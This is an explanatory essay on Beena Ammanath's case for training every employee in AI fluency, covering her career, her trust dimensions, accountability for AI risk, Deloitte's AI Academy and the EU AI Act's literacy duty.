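# Beena Ammanath on AI fluency and training the whole workforce

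## Who is Beena Ammanath, and what does she mean by AI fluency?

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and business executive who heads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, the part of the consulting firm Deloitte that studies how companies use artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 she founded Humans For AI, a nonprofit that teaches the basics of AI to people outside the field, and in 2022 she published *Trustworthy AI*, a guide to AI ethics for business leaders. She argues that everyone in a company, from the board to the interns, needs AI fluency, meaning enough understanding of what AI does and how it fails to use it at work and ask sensible questions about it. Her reasons are partly practical, since people tend to ignore tools they don't understand, and partly ethical, since the people who use a tool can report it when something looks wrong.

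### Career

Ammanath studied computer science in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In Experian's *Why the AI Industry Must Embrace Diversity*, an interview from her later years at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, she recalls that AI was one of the courses but nobody really wanted to take it. Self-driving cars and personalised marketing seemed too far-fetched.

Her first job was as a developer for SQL Server, a Microsoft database product, when companies mainly used databases to record transactions. When companies later began gathering stored data in one place and running reports on it, a practice called business intelligence, she set up the first business intelligence team at the online broker E*TRADE. In the podcast interview *An Outlook on AI Ethics with Beena Ammanath*, from Pondering AI, she says the difficulties there were cultural as well as technical. People raised questions similar to those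 they now ask about AI, such as whether it will displace work or replace existing systems. She told Experian that data warehouses did not replace transaction databases, and that big data did not replace data warehouses. That history probably explains some of her optimism about AI and jobs.

Ammanath moved between industries because she was curious about how each one used data. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, lists Thomson Reuters, British Telecom and Bank of America among her employers. She became vice president for data and analytics at GE Digital, the software arm of General Electric, and then went to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where she was Global Vice President of AI, Data and Innovation in 2018, according to Alameda County. She joined Deloitte in 2019, according to one of the firm's profiles of her.

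Her role at Deloitte seems to have changed since then. That profile put her in charge of the firm's work on trustworthy AI and ethical technology, and another described her as leading "Trustworthy Tech Ethics". Deloitte's *Beena Ammanath* instead lists her as the leader of the AI Institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and the firm's AI Incubator. It looks like the most recent of the three because it alone lists her 2023 book *Zero Latency Leadership*. These roles give her a professional stake in the subject, because Deloitte advises companies on adopting AI and her recommendations to them include training staff.

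### Humans For AI

The first version of her argument came out of hiring. Ammanath had set up several data science teams, and the people on them were too much alike. Companies were competing for candidates with doctorates in machine learning, and she struggled to find women or people of colour. She also thought the companies misunderstood what an AI team was. An AI product needs software engineers, product managers, testers and designers as well as data scientists, and those jobs require only a basic grasp of AI, not a doctorate. She told Pondering AI that her plan was to "surround the homogeneous group of data scientists with diversity of thought". By diversity she meant education and professional background as much as gender and race. When Experian's interviewer suggested hiring PhDs from a range of subjects, she objected that a team of PhDs wasn't diverse, whatever they had studied.

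To explain why a more varied team would build better AI, Ammanath told Experian about an image recognition program that could identify boots and flip-flops as shoes but not women's heels. She said the two men who wrote it had not thought to train it on heels. She named neither the program nor the programmers, so the story is little more than an illustration. Her other example, about professional knowledge, was a lawyer friend who kept complaining that a mobile app built for lawyers didn't fit the way he worked. At the time, computer scientists would interview a lawyer and then build a legal product on their own. Ammanath expected that within five or ten years lawyers would have to lead the design themselves.

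Ammanath also thought AI gave women and minorities a chance to prepare early for new jobs. The internet and mobile phones had created jobs, such as iOS developer, that nobody had trained for in advance, and she expected AI to do the same. She told Experian that if people had foreseen the iOS developer 30 years ago, the shortage of women in technology would not exist. Earlier, at GE Digital, she had called recruitment only half of the problem in TechNewsWorld's *For Most Women, STEM Is an Uphill Battle*. The other half, she said, was that women leave or stall, with 130 men promoted to manager for every 100 women. This is hard to reconcile with her claim to Experian, because early training in AI does little to keep women in their jobs or get them promoted.

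In March 2020 she described the charity's programmes in AI Trends' *Beena Ammanath Boosts Women and Diversity in Tech as AI Expands*. It had set up the Alliance for Inclusive AI with the University of California, Berkeley, a foundation to give scholarships to women and minorities who wanted to study AI there. It was planning a virtual conference for that May with sessions by profession, such as AI for nurses, physical therapists and elementary school teachers. "Ambassadors" in various countries organised local meetups, and an online community put experts in touch with novices. Anyone who wanted to learn to code went to a partner organisation. In a magazine column, *How AI Must Change to Foster Diversity in Tech*, Ammanath also mentions events for women's groups, a scheme in which college students taught AI fluency to high schoolers in underserved communities, and AI training at Berkeley for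 survivors of human trafficking.

It's hard to tell how many people all this reached. Humans For AI's community page gives its mission as a target, "1 million diverse humans in AI by 2025". Neither that page nor Ammanath's own accounts of the programmes give the number of scholarships awarded, students taught, or people who went on to work in AI. The charity is good evidence of what she wanted people to learn, but it doesn't yet show that learning it changed who builds AI.

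### From builders to everyone else

Humans For AI aimed at a wide audience from early on. In its mission statement on GoFundMe's *Humans for Ai* page, the charity predicts that AI will change how nurses, pilots, investment bankers and farmers do their jobs. Over the years, the audience changed less than Ammanath's reason for wanting to teach it.

In 2020, Ammanath's reason for training everyone was largely employability. "Anybody who is part of the workforce today needs basic AI literacy," she told AI Trends, because every job would involve using AI in some form. By July 2021 she was also citing risk. In *Everyone in Your Organization Needs to Understand AI Ethics* (2021), written for Harvard Business Review, she and Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, argued that companies overlook some of the greatest sources of ethical risk: the procurement officers who buy AI, the senior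 leaders who lack the expertise to vet it, and the data scientists and engineers who don't understand its ethical risks. Monitaur's short summary of the article lists basic AI literacy as the first step, as a way to remove fear.

She also uses different people as examples. In the Experian interview, she describes a lawyer who might help design an AI product. On Pondering AI, she describes an accountant in the finance department who only uses AI software but should still be able to "raise a flag" if it seems to pose a risk.

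In the same interview, Ammanath extends the argument beyond the workplace. The host, Kimberly Nevala, had said that she would not put an insurer's tracking device in her car because the company might judge her driving in ways she disagreed with. Ammanath replied that millions of people lack the basic technology literacy even to ask how a company might misuse their data. She said her mother would not think to ask, and her teenagers would happily give a music service any of their data because it then recommends the right songs.

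Workplace training doesn't reach Ammanath's mother or her teenagers. She puts much of the burden on companies, and wants them to tell customers what they will and won't do with their data. Her teenagers are not a good example of a lack of literacy, because later in the interview she describes her children as fully aware of what they can do with technology and less worried about sharing data than about climate change. If she is right, more AI literacy might not change their behaviour much.

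In more recent interviews, she keeps her earlier reasons but puts more weight on adoption, meaning whether employees actually use the AI their company has bought or built. In *Navigating AI Disruption and the Fear of Worker Displacement*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Tomorrowist from SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, she argues that AI succeeds in a company only if people adopt it, and that people won't adopt what frightens them. She says literacy reduces that fear and also produces ideas, since employees who know what deep learning or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) is can see which parts of their own jobs it might improve. She also warns that somebody who knows AI will take the job of somebody who doesn't. Her example is again an accountant, who needs to learn the profession's AI tools or end up like a bookkeeper using pen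 and paper in the age of Excel.

She thinks leaders share that responsibility with workers. She recalls building models to read X-rays, which her team saw as a gain in productivity. The X-ray operators saw half of their work disappearing, with no reason to expect that more people would need X-rays. She says leaders tend to stop at announcing the freed-up time, when they should be working out what the new job is.

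By February 2026, when Ammanath recorded an interview for the AI-First Podcast, the boards she advises had also changed their focus. They used to ask her about risk and governance, but over the previous 12 months they had mostly wanted to know what their competitors were doing and whether they were falling behind. Ammanath still talked about risk. She said that AI was not yet fully reliable in every use, that people should stay in charge of it, and that literacy was part of governing it for everyone, including a marketing intern evaluating a new tool.

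She is less consistent about jobs. In 2025 she told Tomorrowist that the fear of displacement was real and that some displacement would happen. A few months later she told the AI-First Podcast that she no longer even heard the conversation about AI replacing people. She spends a lot of her time with boards, so what she hears may reflect their concerns more than their employees'.

### What counts as fluency

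Ammanath uses "AI fluency" and "AI literacy" to mean much the same thing, and her argument doesn't depend on a difference between them. She never formally defines either term in these interviews, but her descriptions are fairly consistent. A fluent employee understands the core concepts and has a realistic idea of what AI can and cannot do. They can judge whether a news story about AI matters to their organisation. They know AI's risks as well as its value, which questions to ask about a tool, and which expert to go to if the answers look bad. In 2025 she added that, beyond the basics, people should learn the AI tools specific to their occupation.

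Ammanath's idea of AI fluency does not include programming. She told the AI-First Podcast that a board member does not have to "start writing algorithms". Years earlier, she told Experian that people should understand the core concepts but did not need to know every little thing about how to build an AI program. Her son, then 14, took no programming classes, and she told him to concentrate on concepts and on finding different ways to solve a problem. She suspected that humans might not be doing the programming for much longer anyway.

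She doesn't say how much of each thing is enough. She mentions deep learning and AI agents as things an employee might understand, but that could take a ten-minute video or a term of evening classes, and she sets no syllabus or test to show which she means. A short course may well be enough to make somebody less afraid of a tool. The accountant who is supposed to flag problems has the harder task of noticing that a particular result is wrong or unfair, and knowing in general that AI makes mistakes may not help much with that.

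Upskilling means teaching people new skills for the job they already have, such as when an accountant learns to use AI accounting software. Reskilling means training people for a different job. Ammanath told TechNewsWorld that driverless transport would need fewer drivers and more programmers and support staff. Training those drivers as support staff would be reskilling. She tends to mention upskilling and reskilling together and says that both come down to basic AI literacy. That is plausible as a starting point, though a driver who wants to become a programmer needs much more.

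### The dimensions of trust

If employees are to ask sensible questions about an AI system, they need some idea of what could be wrong with it. Ammanath's book supplies a list. She calls an AI system trustworthy when it has the qualities that its use requires, and these qualities are the dimensions of trust. The book gives a chapter to each of nine headings, and Ammanath's own short summary of it explains them roughly as follows:

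- Fair and impartial: it does not, for example, give a mortgage applicant a worse score because of ethnic background.
- Robust and reliable: it stays accurate over time and copes with messy real-world data.
- Transparent: people know when they are dealing with an AI, for instance on the phone.
- Explainable: people can understand how it works without a PhD.
- Secure: criminals cannot corrupt it.
- Safe: it does not cause physical, financial or emotional harm.
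- Privacy: it respects what people and organisations expect to keep private.
- Accountable: a human being answers for what it does, since nobody can punish an equation.
- Responsible: somebody has asked whether releasing it is a good idea at all, and sometimes the answer is no.

The headings overlap, and Ammanath doesn't always distinguish between them when she talks. On the AI-First Podcast, she says medicine needs transparency and so cannot use "black box" algorithms, whose workings nobody can follow. By the definitions in her summary, that is a point about explainability.

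She is firmer that the importance of each of the nine depends on the use case, meaning the particular application of AI. In the summary, she describes two companies that buy the same software for detecting people. One puts it in a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians, and the other uses it in a stadium to count visitors to the concession stands. Missing a person could cause a death in the first case and a slightly wrong total in the second. Her own work taught her that the importance of fairness also varies by use case. In the early 2010s, when most of the headlines were about bias, she was predicting jet engine failures and the output of wind turbines. She told the AI-First Podcast that in this work bias "really doesn't matter" and reliability does.

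## Why does she say ethics cannot be left to data scientists?

If bias matters in a mortgage model and hardly matters in an engine model, somebody has to decide which qualities each new AI system needs and how much error to tolerate. Ammanath gives two reasons for not leaving this to data scientists. One is that accepting a risk is a business decision, so executives, lawyers and risk managers must share it. The other is that people who use AI meet problems its builders don't see, so every employee must be able to raise them. She often makes the two points together, but a company could accept one without the other. For example, a bank could let its risk committee rule on every AI system without teaching its branch staff anything about AI.

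### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Ammanath's best example is facial recognition. In an interview with Kate Kaye for the technology news site Protocol, she said that bias is terrible when police use the software to flag people as criminals. She was less sure about using it at traffic lights to find possible victims of human trafficking, and asked whether we would still want it there if it was biased but 60% better than people working alone. She has drawn a similar contrast with software that spots drowsy factory workers, where some bias might be acceptable.

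Accuracy figures alone can't settle these cases. Suppose a factory system and a police system have the same error rates, and each wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people from one ethnic group and 5 in 1,000 from another. In a factory with 1,000 workers from each group, one check of everybody would wrongly flag about six people, who would have to explain that they were awake. If the police scan 100,000 people from each group, they will flag about 100 innocent people from one and 500 from the other, and some of them could be detained. The two systems are equally biased, but they differ in how much a false alarm harms a person, how easily that person can correct it, and what happens when the system misses somebody.

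Data scientists can measure the software's error rates and trade one kind of error for another by changing the confidence level at which it raises an alarm. But they can't determine from their data how many innocent people the police should be allowed to stop to catch one suspect. That depends on the law and on what the organisation is prepared to defend in public, and data scientists have no special authority on either.

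The example has some weaknesses. Software can detect drowsiness from a face without identifying the person, so the factory and the police would probably use different software with different error rates. Ammanath's 60% is also hard to interpret because she doesn't explain whether it means more victims found or fewer mistakes, or how many other people the cameras would wrongly flag. A biased system could do better overall and still miss most of the victims from one ethnic group. But these are all reasons to have more people examine the decision, so they support her conclusion more than they weaken it.

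*When AI goes rogue* (SiliconANGLE, 2017), which is built around an interview with Ammanath, describes a real case with the same structure. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for his part in a drive-by shooting, based partly on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the algorithm, which the company kept secret. The state supreme court ruled against him, on the grounds that knowing the program's result was transparency enough. The article also cites a simulation in which machine learning cut crime by 24.8% with no increase in incarceration. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't settle the legal question of whether a defendant may see how the program works.

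In *Ethics and AI*, another Harvard Business Review article, Blackman and Ammanath say that discussions of AI ethics should include technologists, legal and compliance experts, ethicists and business leaders. Blackman gave the reason more bluntly in SAP's *Giving AI a Moral Compass*, where he said that data scientists "can't math their way out of these problems". Ammanath had earlier focused more on professional knowledge. In SiliconANGLE's *As AI growth outpaces regulation, HPE invests in humans to provide stability* (2017), she said that a computer scientist in charge of a product may not know a field's checks and balances, and so may leave out the right guardrails.

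This list doesn't include the people a system affects, such as the factory worker or the driver at the traffic light. Business leaders know how a risk could hurt the company, but they can also be too willing to accept one that would hurt somebody else. Ammanath did tell Protocol that project teams should ask, as a standard question, whom a system will leave behind, but she didn't suggest putting that question to the people concerned.

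### What users see

Ammanath also argues that the risk of an AI tool depends on how people use it. She told Protocol that companies using AI are "equally responsible" with the technology companies that build it. "Equally" may be too strong, since a company that buys software often can't inspect the data behind it. But the buyer sees what the software does once real work depends on it, and within the company, the staff see most of this.

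Ammanath gives the example of an accountant who notices something wrong with the finance software. She doesn't describe the fault, but the software might, for example, record a whole year's insurance payment as a cost for January. An accountant would see at once that January's profit was too low. A developer could test the program on thousands of invoices without noticing the mistake, because each invoice had the right amount on it.

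She tells a fuller story in Chief Executive's *Who Is Accountable When AI Fails?*. Akmal, the head of procurement at an invented company, persuades his chief financial officer to pay for AI that searches for suppliers and recommends what to buy. Several months later the financial officer rings him, furious, because the invoices for one project show the company paying nearly 15% more per ton for raw materials. Akmal's team had optimised for efficiency and timeliness, so the software may have been doing what they had asked. The financial officer could catch this without understanding machine learning because he knew what a ton used to cost.

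This makes Ammanath's claim plausible, but Akmal's problem is about the easiest kind to find, because it shows up in a number that somebody already checks and can compare with an old price. Many of the AI faults that worry people have neither feature.

### Two cases of good intentions

Harmful projects often start with a sensible purpose. Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, recalled that Ammanath wrote a 2018 article called *Educating Against Good Intention*, and Ammanath gives two examples that fit the title.

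She told Pondering AI about working at a jet engine manufacturer whose data team wanted to predict engine failures so that engineers could fix engines before they delayed flights. The team found that the data also showed how individual pilots flew, including whether they handled the aircraft in ways that wore out the engine. The company wanted to use this in pilots' performance evaluations. The team went to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and found no guidelines. They didn't share the data on individual pilots, and the airline improved its training instead, partly by making it more like a game.

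This case supports the claim about risk. The team had an accurate and useful finding, but it couldn't use statistics to decide whether it was fair to judge pilots on data that nobody had collected for that purpose. The case does little to support the claim about users, because the data team itself found the problem, which is odd for Ammanath's most detailed example of an ethical problem. In the same interview, she calls the project team "the best team" to work out what could go wrong, since its members know what they are building. She can hold both views if builders are meant to identify many of the dangers and other people are meant to help decide what to do about them.

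It also isn't clear how the airline knew what to change in its training if the manufacturer withheld the data. Presumably the team passed on the general pattern without the names. Ammanath says only that the training "hopefully" led to better flying and gives no measured result.

Aviation has more experience with this question than her account suggests. *Extending the Wingspan of Data* (2024), written by a safety data team and published by the Air Line Pilots Association, describes voluntary reporting schemes and programmes in which airlines and pilots collect and analyse flight data to improve safety. An Airbus A350 has as many as 400,000 data parameters, some of which describe the pilot as well as the plane. Another answer is to give the information to the pilots. In *Empowered Pilots, Safer Flights*, Bowman (2025), a manager at GE Aerospace, describes a company product that shows pilots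 personalised data about their flying with the identifying details removed.

Her other case is a plan to predict which employees might leave by combining their email with their social media activity. The aim is reasonable, since a manager who knows that somebody is unhappy can try to keep them, but few people would expect their employer to combine their work emails with posts they wrote for friends. Ammanath told Pondering AI that marketers were already merging data this way in the early 2000s, adding data they had bought to what customers had given them. A customer who gave a name and address might not know how large the resulting profile was.

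The retention plan is a better example than the jet engines of why everybody should be trained. An employee could see the problem from a one-sentence description and object without knowing how the prediction works. But ordinary employees might not hear about such a plan in time, or feel safe objecting to it.

### What a lay user can't see

Statistical bias is much harder to notice. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 50% of qualified men and 60% of equally qualified women. A manager who sees 20 such applicants of each sex will see about 10 men and 12 women rejected, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 2,000 of each sex, the tool would reject about 1,000 men and 1,200 women. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but no single manager sees that many applicants. Many managers will see only the shortlist and never learn whom the tool rejected.

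To find this bias, someone has to gather records from the whole company, know each applicant's sex and have a defensible way of deciding who was qualified. That is work for specialists, as is checking whether a model has slowly become less accurate or whether an attacker has tampered with its training data. A three-hour course on AI ethics would not enable an accountant to do any of this, and it could do harm if it left people confident that they would notice a biased system.

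Staff can still tell when a result contradicts the records or common sense of their trade, when colleagues start using a tool for something it wasn't bought for, or when several customers make the same complaint. They can also ask simple questions that take a specialist to answer, such as whether the vendor tested a hiring tool on applicants like theirs, and notice when nobody can answer.

Ammanath told Protocol that employees should know what questions to ask and "whom to call" if the answers aren't right, which is a lower bar than being able to audit software. Her argument therefore survives the objection, but it depends heavily on whether the person they call can investigate. If a company trains 10,000 employees but has nobody who can test a model for bias, employees will report suspicions that the company can't check.

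### If everyone is responsible

When the financial officer asks Akmal who is responsible for the higher prices, Akmal doesn't know. Ammanath considers the vendor, the data scientists who adjusted the system, Akmal's team for choosing the wrong goals, and the financial officer himself, who approved the purchase. All of them played a part, and each could blame somebody else. Making every employee responsible for AI ethics could produce the same argument on a larger scale.

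She replies that before a project starts, a company should name who is accountable, for what, and to whom. She also thinks companies should worry less about whom to blame than about whom to call on to fix the problem. Akmal's company, for example, might make him accountable for the prices the software pays and assign one of the data scientists to change the software's goals when he asks.

This works better if reporting a problem and answering for it are separate duties. Every employee can have the duty to report, while a named person has the duty to act. Ammanath doesn't always keep the two apart. She writes of employees at any level embracing "their accountability", and her definition of the word requires both the AI system and the people who build and use it to explain their decisions. Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that people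 use the word in widely varying ways when discussing AI. Ammanath's requirement for explanation is also awkward in practice, because a company most needs somebody to answer for a system when nobody can explain what it did.

She also has mixed views on punishment. In the Chief Executive article she suggests that an advisory board could promote accountability through oversight and "clear penalties" for bad outcomes. In the next paragraph she warns that engineers may limit what they attempt if they fear for their careers over results they couldn't predict. The same fear could keep people from reporting problems, since Akmal has reason not to mention the 15% if he expects to lose his job over it.

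Leaving ethics entirely to a specialist also has problems. In *Responsibility is not only a role*, a chapter of a report on trust in AI by the IT company Kainos, Ray Eitel-Porter of the consultancy Accenture warns that once a company has an ethics team, everybody else may stop worrying about ethics. Accenture trains everyone who works with data and AI, and has a central group of experts staff can consult on difficult cases. Ammanath similarly says in the chapter that an AI ethicist is not the "be-all solution", and that a company has to ask whether its ethicist is senior enough to change how the business works.

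Will Griffin of the AI company Hypergiant says some technology companies hire the best ethicists and send them around the world to give talks, but don't give them the support they need to change the company's own products. If a full-time ethicist can't change a product, an accountant who raises a concern is unlikely to. Gerlinde Weger, an AI ethics consultant, worries that employees are already coping with so much change that one more thing to learn may be too much. She would add ethical questions to forms that staff already fill in, such as the risk profile that financial firms require for every project.

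Kaye pressed Ammanath on whether raising concerns changes anything at Deloitte. The firm had won a $106 million contract in 2020 to build the Pentagon's AI development platform, and Kaye asked whether anyone on such projects considers what could go wrong. Ammanath replied that she works on the firm's internal practices rather than for clients, but client teams ask her for advice. Kaye doubted that the advice reached the customer. "I know the conversation is happening," Ammanath said, but she didn't name a project that had changed as a result.

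There is some evidence that shared responsibility can work. For *Holding AI to Account*, researchers observed breast cancer screening and the meetings where specialists from several fields plan cancer treatment. They found that the participants made themselves accountable to each other, and argue that such accountability within an organisation affects how people come to trust AI. This is encouraging for Ammanath's idea of a mixed group deciding on risks together. But the people in those meetings are experts who discuss particular patients face to face, whereas in a company with thousands of employees, most will never meet whoever runs its AI.

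### The 2026 recommendation

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which Ammanath wrote with three co-authors, recommends that companies make oversight of AI "everyone's role". It suggests including oversight in the criteria for judging employees' performance, so that people oversee AI more actively as it takes on more tasks. It also recommends that senior leaders shape the rules, that teams from technology, legal, compliance and business set them up early, and that companies use independent checks where appropriate.

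That is a better answer to the objection about hidden faults than Ammanath gives in her interviews, because it still gives specialists a role. Writing oversight into performance reviews is riskier. It would give employees time and a reason to look for problems, but some might report trivial ones to improve their rating, and a manager whose project was in trouble might still prefer that nobody speak up.

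The main evidence is that companies where senior leaders actively shape AI governance get "significantly greater business value" than those that leave it to technical teams, but no figure is given for the difference. Companies with attentive leaders may also do better for other reasons, and business value doesn't measure how many people a system treats unfairly. At most, the finding supports only the claim that leaders should share decisions about risk. It doesn't show that a company's AI is safer when an accountant can raise concerns about it.

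## What would she have a company do?

In October 2023 Ammanath advised companies to take three steps, in order. The first is to form a steering committee of senior leaders from several business lines and functions, which sets the company's principles for AI and the limits on its use. The second is to give every employee basic training in AI and in the company's own ethical principles. The third is to change everyday processes so that teams record risks and employees have a known way to raise concerns with people who can act on them.

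The training in principles should produce ethics fluency, which means employees know their employer's AI principles, how the company applies them and whom to contact with a concern. The committee has to come first, because employees can't learn principles that nobody has agreed on. But a company could start teaching the basics of AI straight away, since they don't depend on the committee.

Each step does little without the others. If a company trains its staff but has no committee, marketing may decide that buying data about customers is fine while human resources refuses to buy data about job applicants, and neither has a company rule to follow. If it has a committee but no training, few people read the principles. If it has both but doesn't change its processes, employees learn to recognise a problem but have nowhere to report it. If it adds new processes without training, people who know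 nothing about AI will leave the risk form blank.

Ammanath had described a broader plan to Pondering AI, saying that once the main stakeholders agree on principles, the company has to put them into practice through people, processes and technology. The process changes included checking that any software the company buys meets its principles, whichever department buys it, and re-examining models already in use when regulations change. By technology she meant tools that assess whether existing AI fits the principles. The 2023 steps concentrate on people and processes, but a company would probably need the tools too, because somebody has to investigate when an employee suspects a bias that no single user can see.

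### The marketing intern

In Ammanath's example, a marketing intern assessing an AI tool for personalised advertising should know to ask about the data behind it. To see how the three steps fit together, suppose the intern works for a chain of pharmacies. The intern, the tool and the first question below come from Ammanath, and the rest of the story is added for illustration.

- What data did the vendor use to train the tool?
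- Did the people in that data agree to this use of it?
- Which of our customers' records would the tool need, and could the vendor keep them?
- Could an advertisement reveal something private to a person who shares the customer's computer?
- Has the vendor checked whether some groups of customers get worse offers than others?
- Do our own AI principles rule out any of this?

The vendor replies that it trained the tool on purchase records from other shops, with the customers' consent, and that the tool would choose advertisements using each customer's loyalty card history. The pharmacy's principles forbid using prescriptions for advertising, so the intern asks the vendor to exclude them. The vendor agrees, and nobody else needs to be involved.

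Folic acid is a harder case. Many women take it when they are pregnant or hoping to be, but the principles don't cover it because it is sold without a prescription. An advertisement for prams could reveal a woman's pregnancy to her family before she tells them. The intern can't settle this, and the intern's manager probably shouldn't, because the manager wants the sales. The intern writes down the concern and sends it to the company's central team of a privacy lawyer and a data scientist.

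The team runs the tool on old purchase records and finds that it would show baby products to 700 of every 1,000 customers who bought folic acid, and to 50 of every 1,000 who didn't. The tool is in effect predicting who is pregnant. The central team can approve it on condition that the vendor also removes folic acid and similar purchases, because that keeps the company well within its existing limits. If the marketing director objects that advertisements for prams are very profitable, the steering committee has to decide what the company is willing to do to its customers.

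The intern only has to ask, write down the answer and pass it on. Someone else decides whether the risk is acceptable. Even the intern's part may be a lot to expect of somebody on a three-month placement who hopes for a permanent job, so they must be able to pass the answer on without the manager's permission.

### Putting risks in the project plan

Ammanath's most specific proposal for everyday processes is to add an entry for trust and ethics to the project management tools teams already use. Having to fill in a budget and deadlines makes a team think about both, and the new entry would make it think about what could go wrong as well. She suggested that spending even 5% of planning time on risks would help. In a project with 200 planning hours, that is 10 hours, or a two-hour meeting of five people.

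She told Tomorrowist that the team building the product should use the time to imagine that it has been a massive success, and then ask what harm it would do. She accepted that no team can think of everything, but thought it could deal with 75% of the problems it would otherwise discover after launch. She gave no source for that figure, and it's hard to see how anyone would measure it. In Diligent's *AI leadership strategies for a changing world* (2025), a podcast interview for company directors, she said that when leaders don't understand all the side effects, they have to choose whether to use AI at all in that case.

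Ten hours is enough to list the obvious dangers of the pharmacy's tool, but probably not to test it. A fixed percentage also fits badly with Ammanath's view that risks depend on the use case. Five percent may be more than enough for software that predicts when a shop's freezer will break down, but is far too little for software that rejects job applicants. The word "even" suggests she meant 5% as a minimum. Planning time also ends when the project launches, but she told Pondering AI that a company should keep checking whether a model still behaves as it should.

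### Upskilling and reskilling

Ammanath told Tomorrowist that every worker, from new graduate to chief executive, should learn the basics of AI and then the tools of their own occupation. She expects promotions to go to the people who use those tools well, and says workers should ask their employer for training if they need it.

She wants employers to provide more than courses. Her main suggestion is a sandbox, a protected environment where employees can try new AI tools without leaking company data. She also likes hackathons, book clubs, money for books about AI, and an "AI day" when all staff can ask their leaders questions. She thinks leaders should show how they use AI and admit it if they aren't comfortable with it. Most of this is cheap and sensible, but it does more to make people willing to use AI than to help them challenge it.

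Reskilling depends more on leaders, because a company can't train people for a job that nobody has described. Ammanath wants leaders to work out which new jobs AI will create in their industry, then define the skills, goals and career path for each. Few companies seem to have done this. Deloitte reports that 53% of companies are educating the broader workforce to raise its AI fluency, but 84% have not redesigned jobs around AI.

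Meghan Day, who interviewed Ammanath for Diligent, asked how companies can develop junior staff when AI takes over the routine tasks they used to learn from. Ammanath replied that everyone now has to keep learning, and that companies should offer AI fluency training to every new hire, whatever the job. This doesn't really answer the question. Day's co-host, Dottie Schindlinger, later gave the example of paralegals, who learn how a company approaches the law by looking up statutes and reviewing contracts. A paralegal who gives all the contracts to an AI could become very good at using it without learning to recognize a bad contract.

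That is also a problem for Ammanath's argument about risk. Her accountant can catch the finance software's mistakes only because they learned accounting first. Employers may be starting to value that kind of judgement more. In Fortune's *Aha moments, the first ten hours, and other pro tips* (2025), Hayden Brown, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Upwork, said that employers there used to ask mainly for technical expertise, but in the summer of 2025 they put more weight on skills such as problem solving and judgement for the first time.

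### Deloitte's AI Academy

Deloitte's AI Academy, which Ammanath now leads, began as a much narrower program than training for everyone. An early brochure lists technical lectures, coding challenges, a team simulation and an intensive final project, which sounds like a course for people who would build AI. In August 2023 Deloitte aimed to train up to 10,000 professionals in the United States and India, about 2% of the 415,000 people it employed worldwide.

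Deloitte (2023) announced that month that the Academy would add courses on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It was developing its curriculum with universities including Virginia Tech and the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee. The courses ranged from basic fluency to advanced prompt engineering (writing instructions that get better results from a model) and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Technical staff could also earn advanced certifications.

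Training for a particular role doesn't have to be technical. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice* recommends that companies teach the workforce about AI governance and separately train people in particular roles to advise on how AI affects the company's processes and decisions. In the pharmacy chain, everybody might learn that software can guess private facts from a shopping list. Marketing staff would also learn the rules on targeting customers, buyers would learn what to demand in a contract, and data scientists would learn to compare the tool's errors across groups. Ammanath similarly said in ZDNET's *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce* that upskilling can look very different for workers with different skills and experience.

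The Academy has grown a lot since 2023. ESG News' *Deloitte Launches Deloitte Academies to Upskill Workforces in AI, Sustainability, and Innovation* reported that it had trained over 58,000 professionals and brought "40% GenAI fluency across Deloitte". These figures are hard to reconcile, because 58,000 is about 14% of Deloitte's 415,000 people. The 40% may refer to one part of the firm. The Academy now has more than 30 courses for all levels of experience. According to Deloitte, all its US professionals took at least one AI training in the past year, for a total of 300,000 completed trainings.

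Most of these courses are about using or building AI. Ammanath told ZDNET that her team had also released a foundational ethics course in 2023 to help Deloitte's employees spot and reduce the risks of new technologies. Deloitte's *Academy for AI* sells other companies AI training based on the firm's in-house programmes, from general knowledge for beginners to intensive labs for managers. Because Deloitte sells this training, the Academy's figures are partly advertising.

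### The legal duty in the European Union

Ammanath's programme is voluntary, but part of it overlaps with a legal duty in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures on AI literacy. Providers develop AI systems or put their own name on them, and deployers use AI systems in their work, as the pharmacy chain would. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI is used there.

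The original wording required companies to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI on their behalf (quoted in Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025).

The EU has since weakened the duty. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator's guidance, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, quotes the new Article 4 in full. Companies must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. They still have to consider what those people already know, where the AI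 will be used and on whom. But they no longer have to reach a "sufficient level", and under a new sentence they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

National authorities were due to begin enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026, according to the European Commission guidance summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The weaker version had taken effect a week earlier.

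Ammanath asks for more than the law requires in most respects. She would train every employee, while Article 4 covers only those who deal with AI systems. In an office where everyone has a chatbot, the two groups may be nearly the same. Article 4 doesn't require a steering committee, a set of ethical principles or an escalation route, and the Bundesnetzagentur adds that companies need neither standardised courses nor an AI officer. But the law also covers contractors and service providers, whom a programme for employees could easily miss.

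The AI Act's definition of AI literacy also includes people affected by AI, such as Ammanath's mother if an insurer used AI to set her premium. But Article 4 doesn't require the insurer to teach its customers anything.

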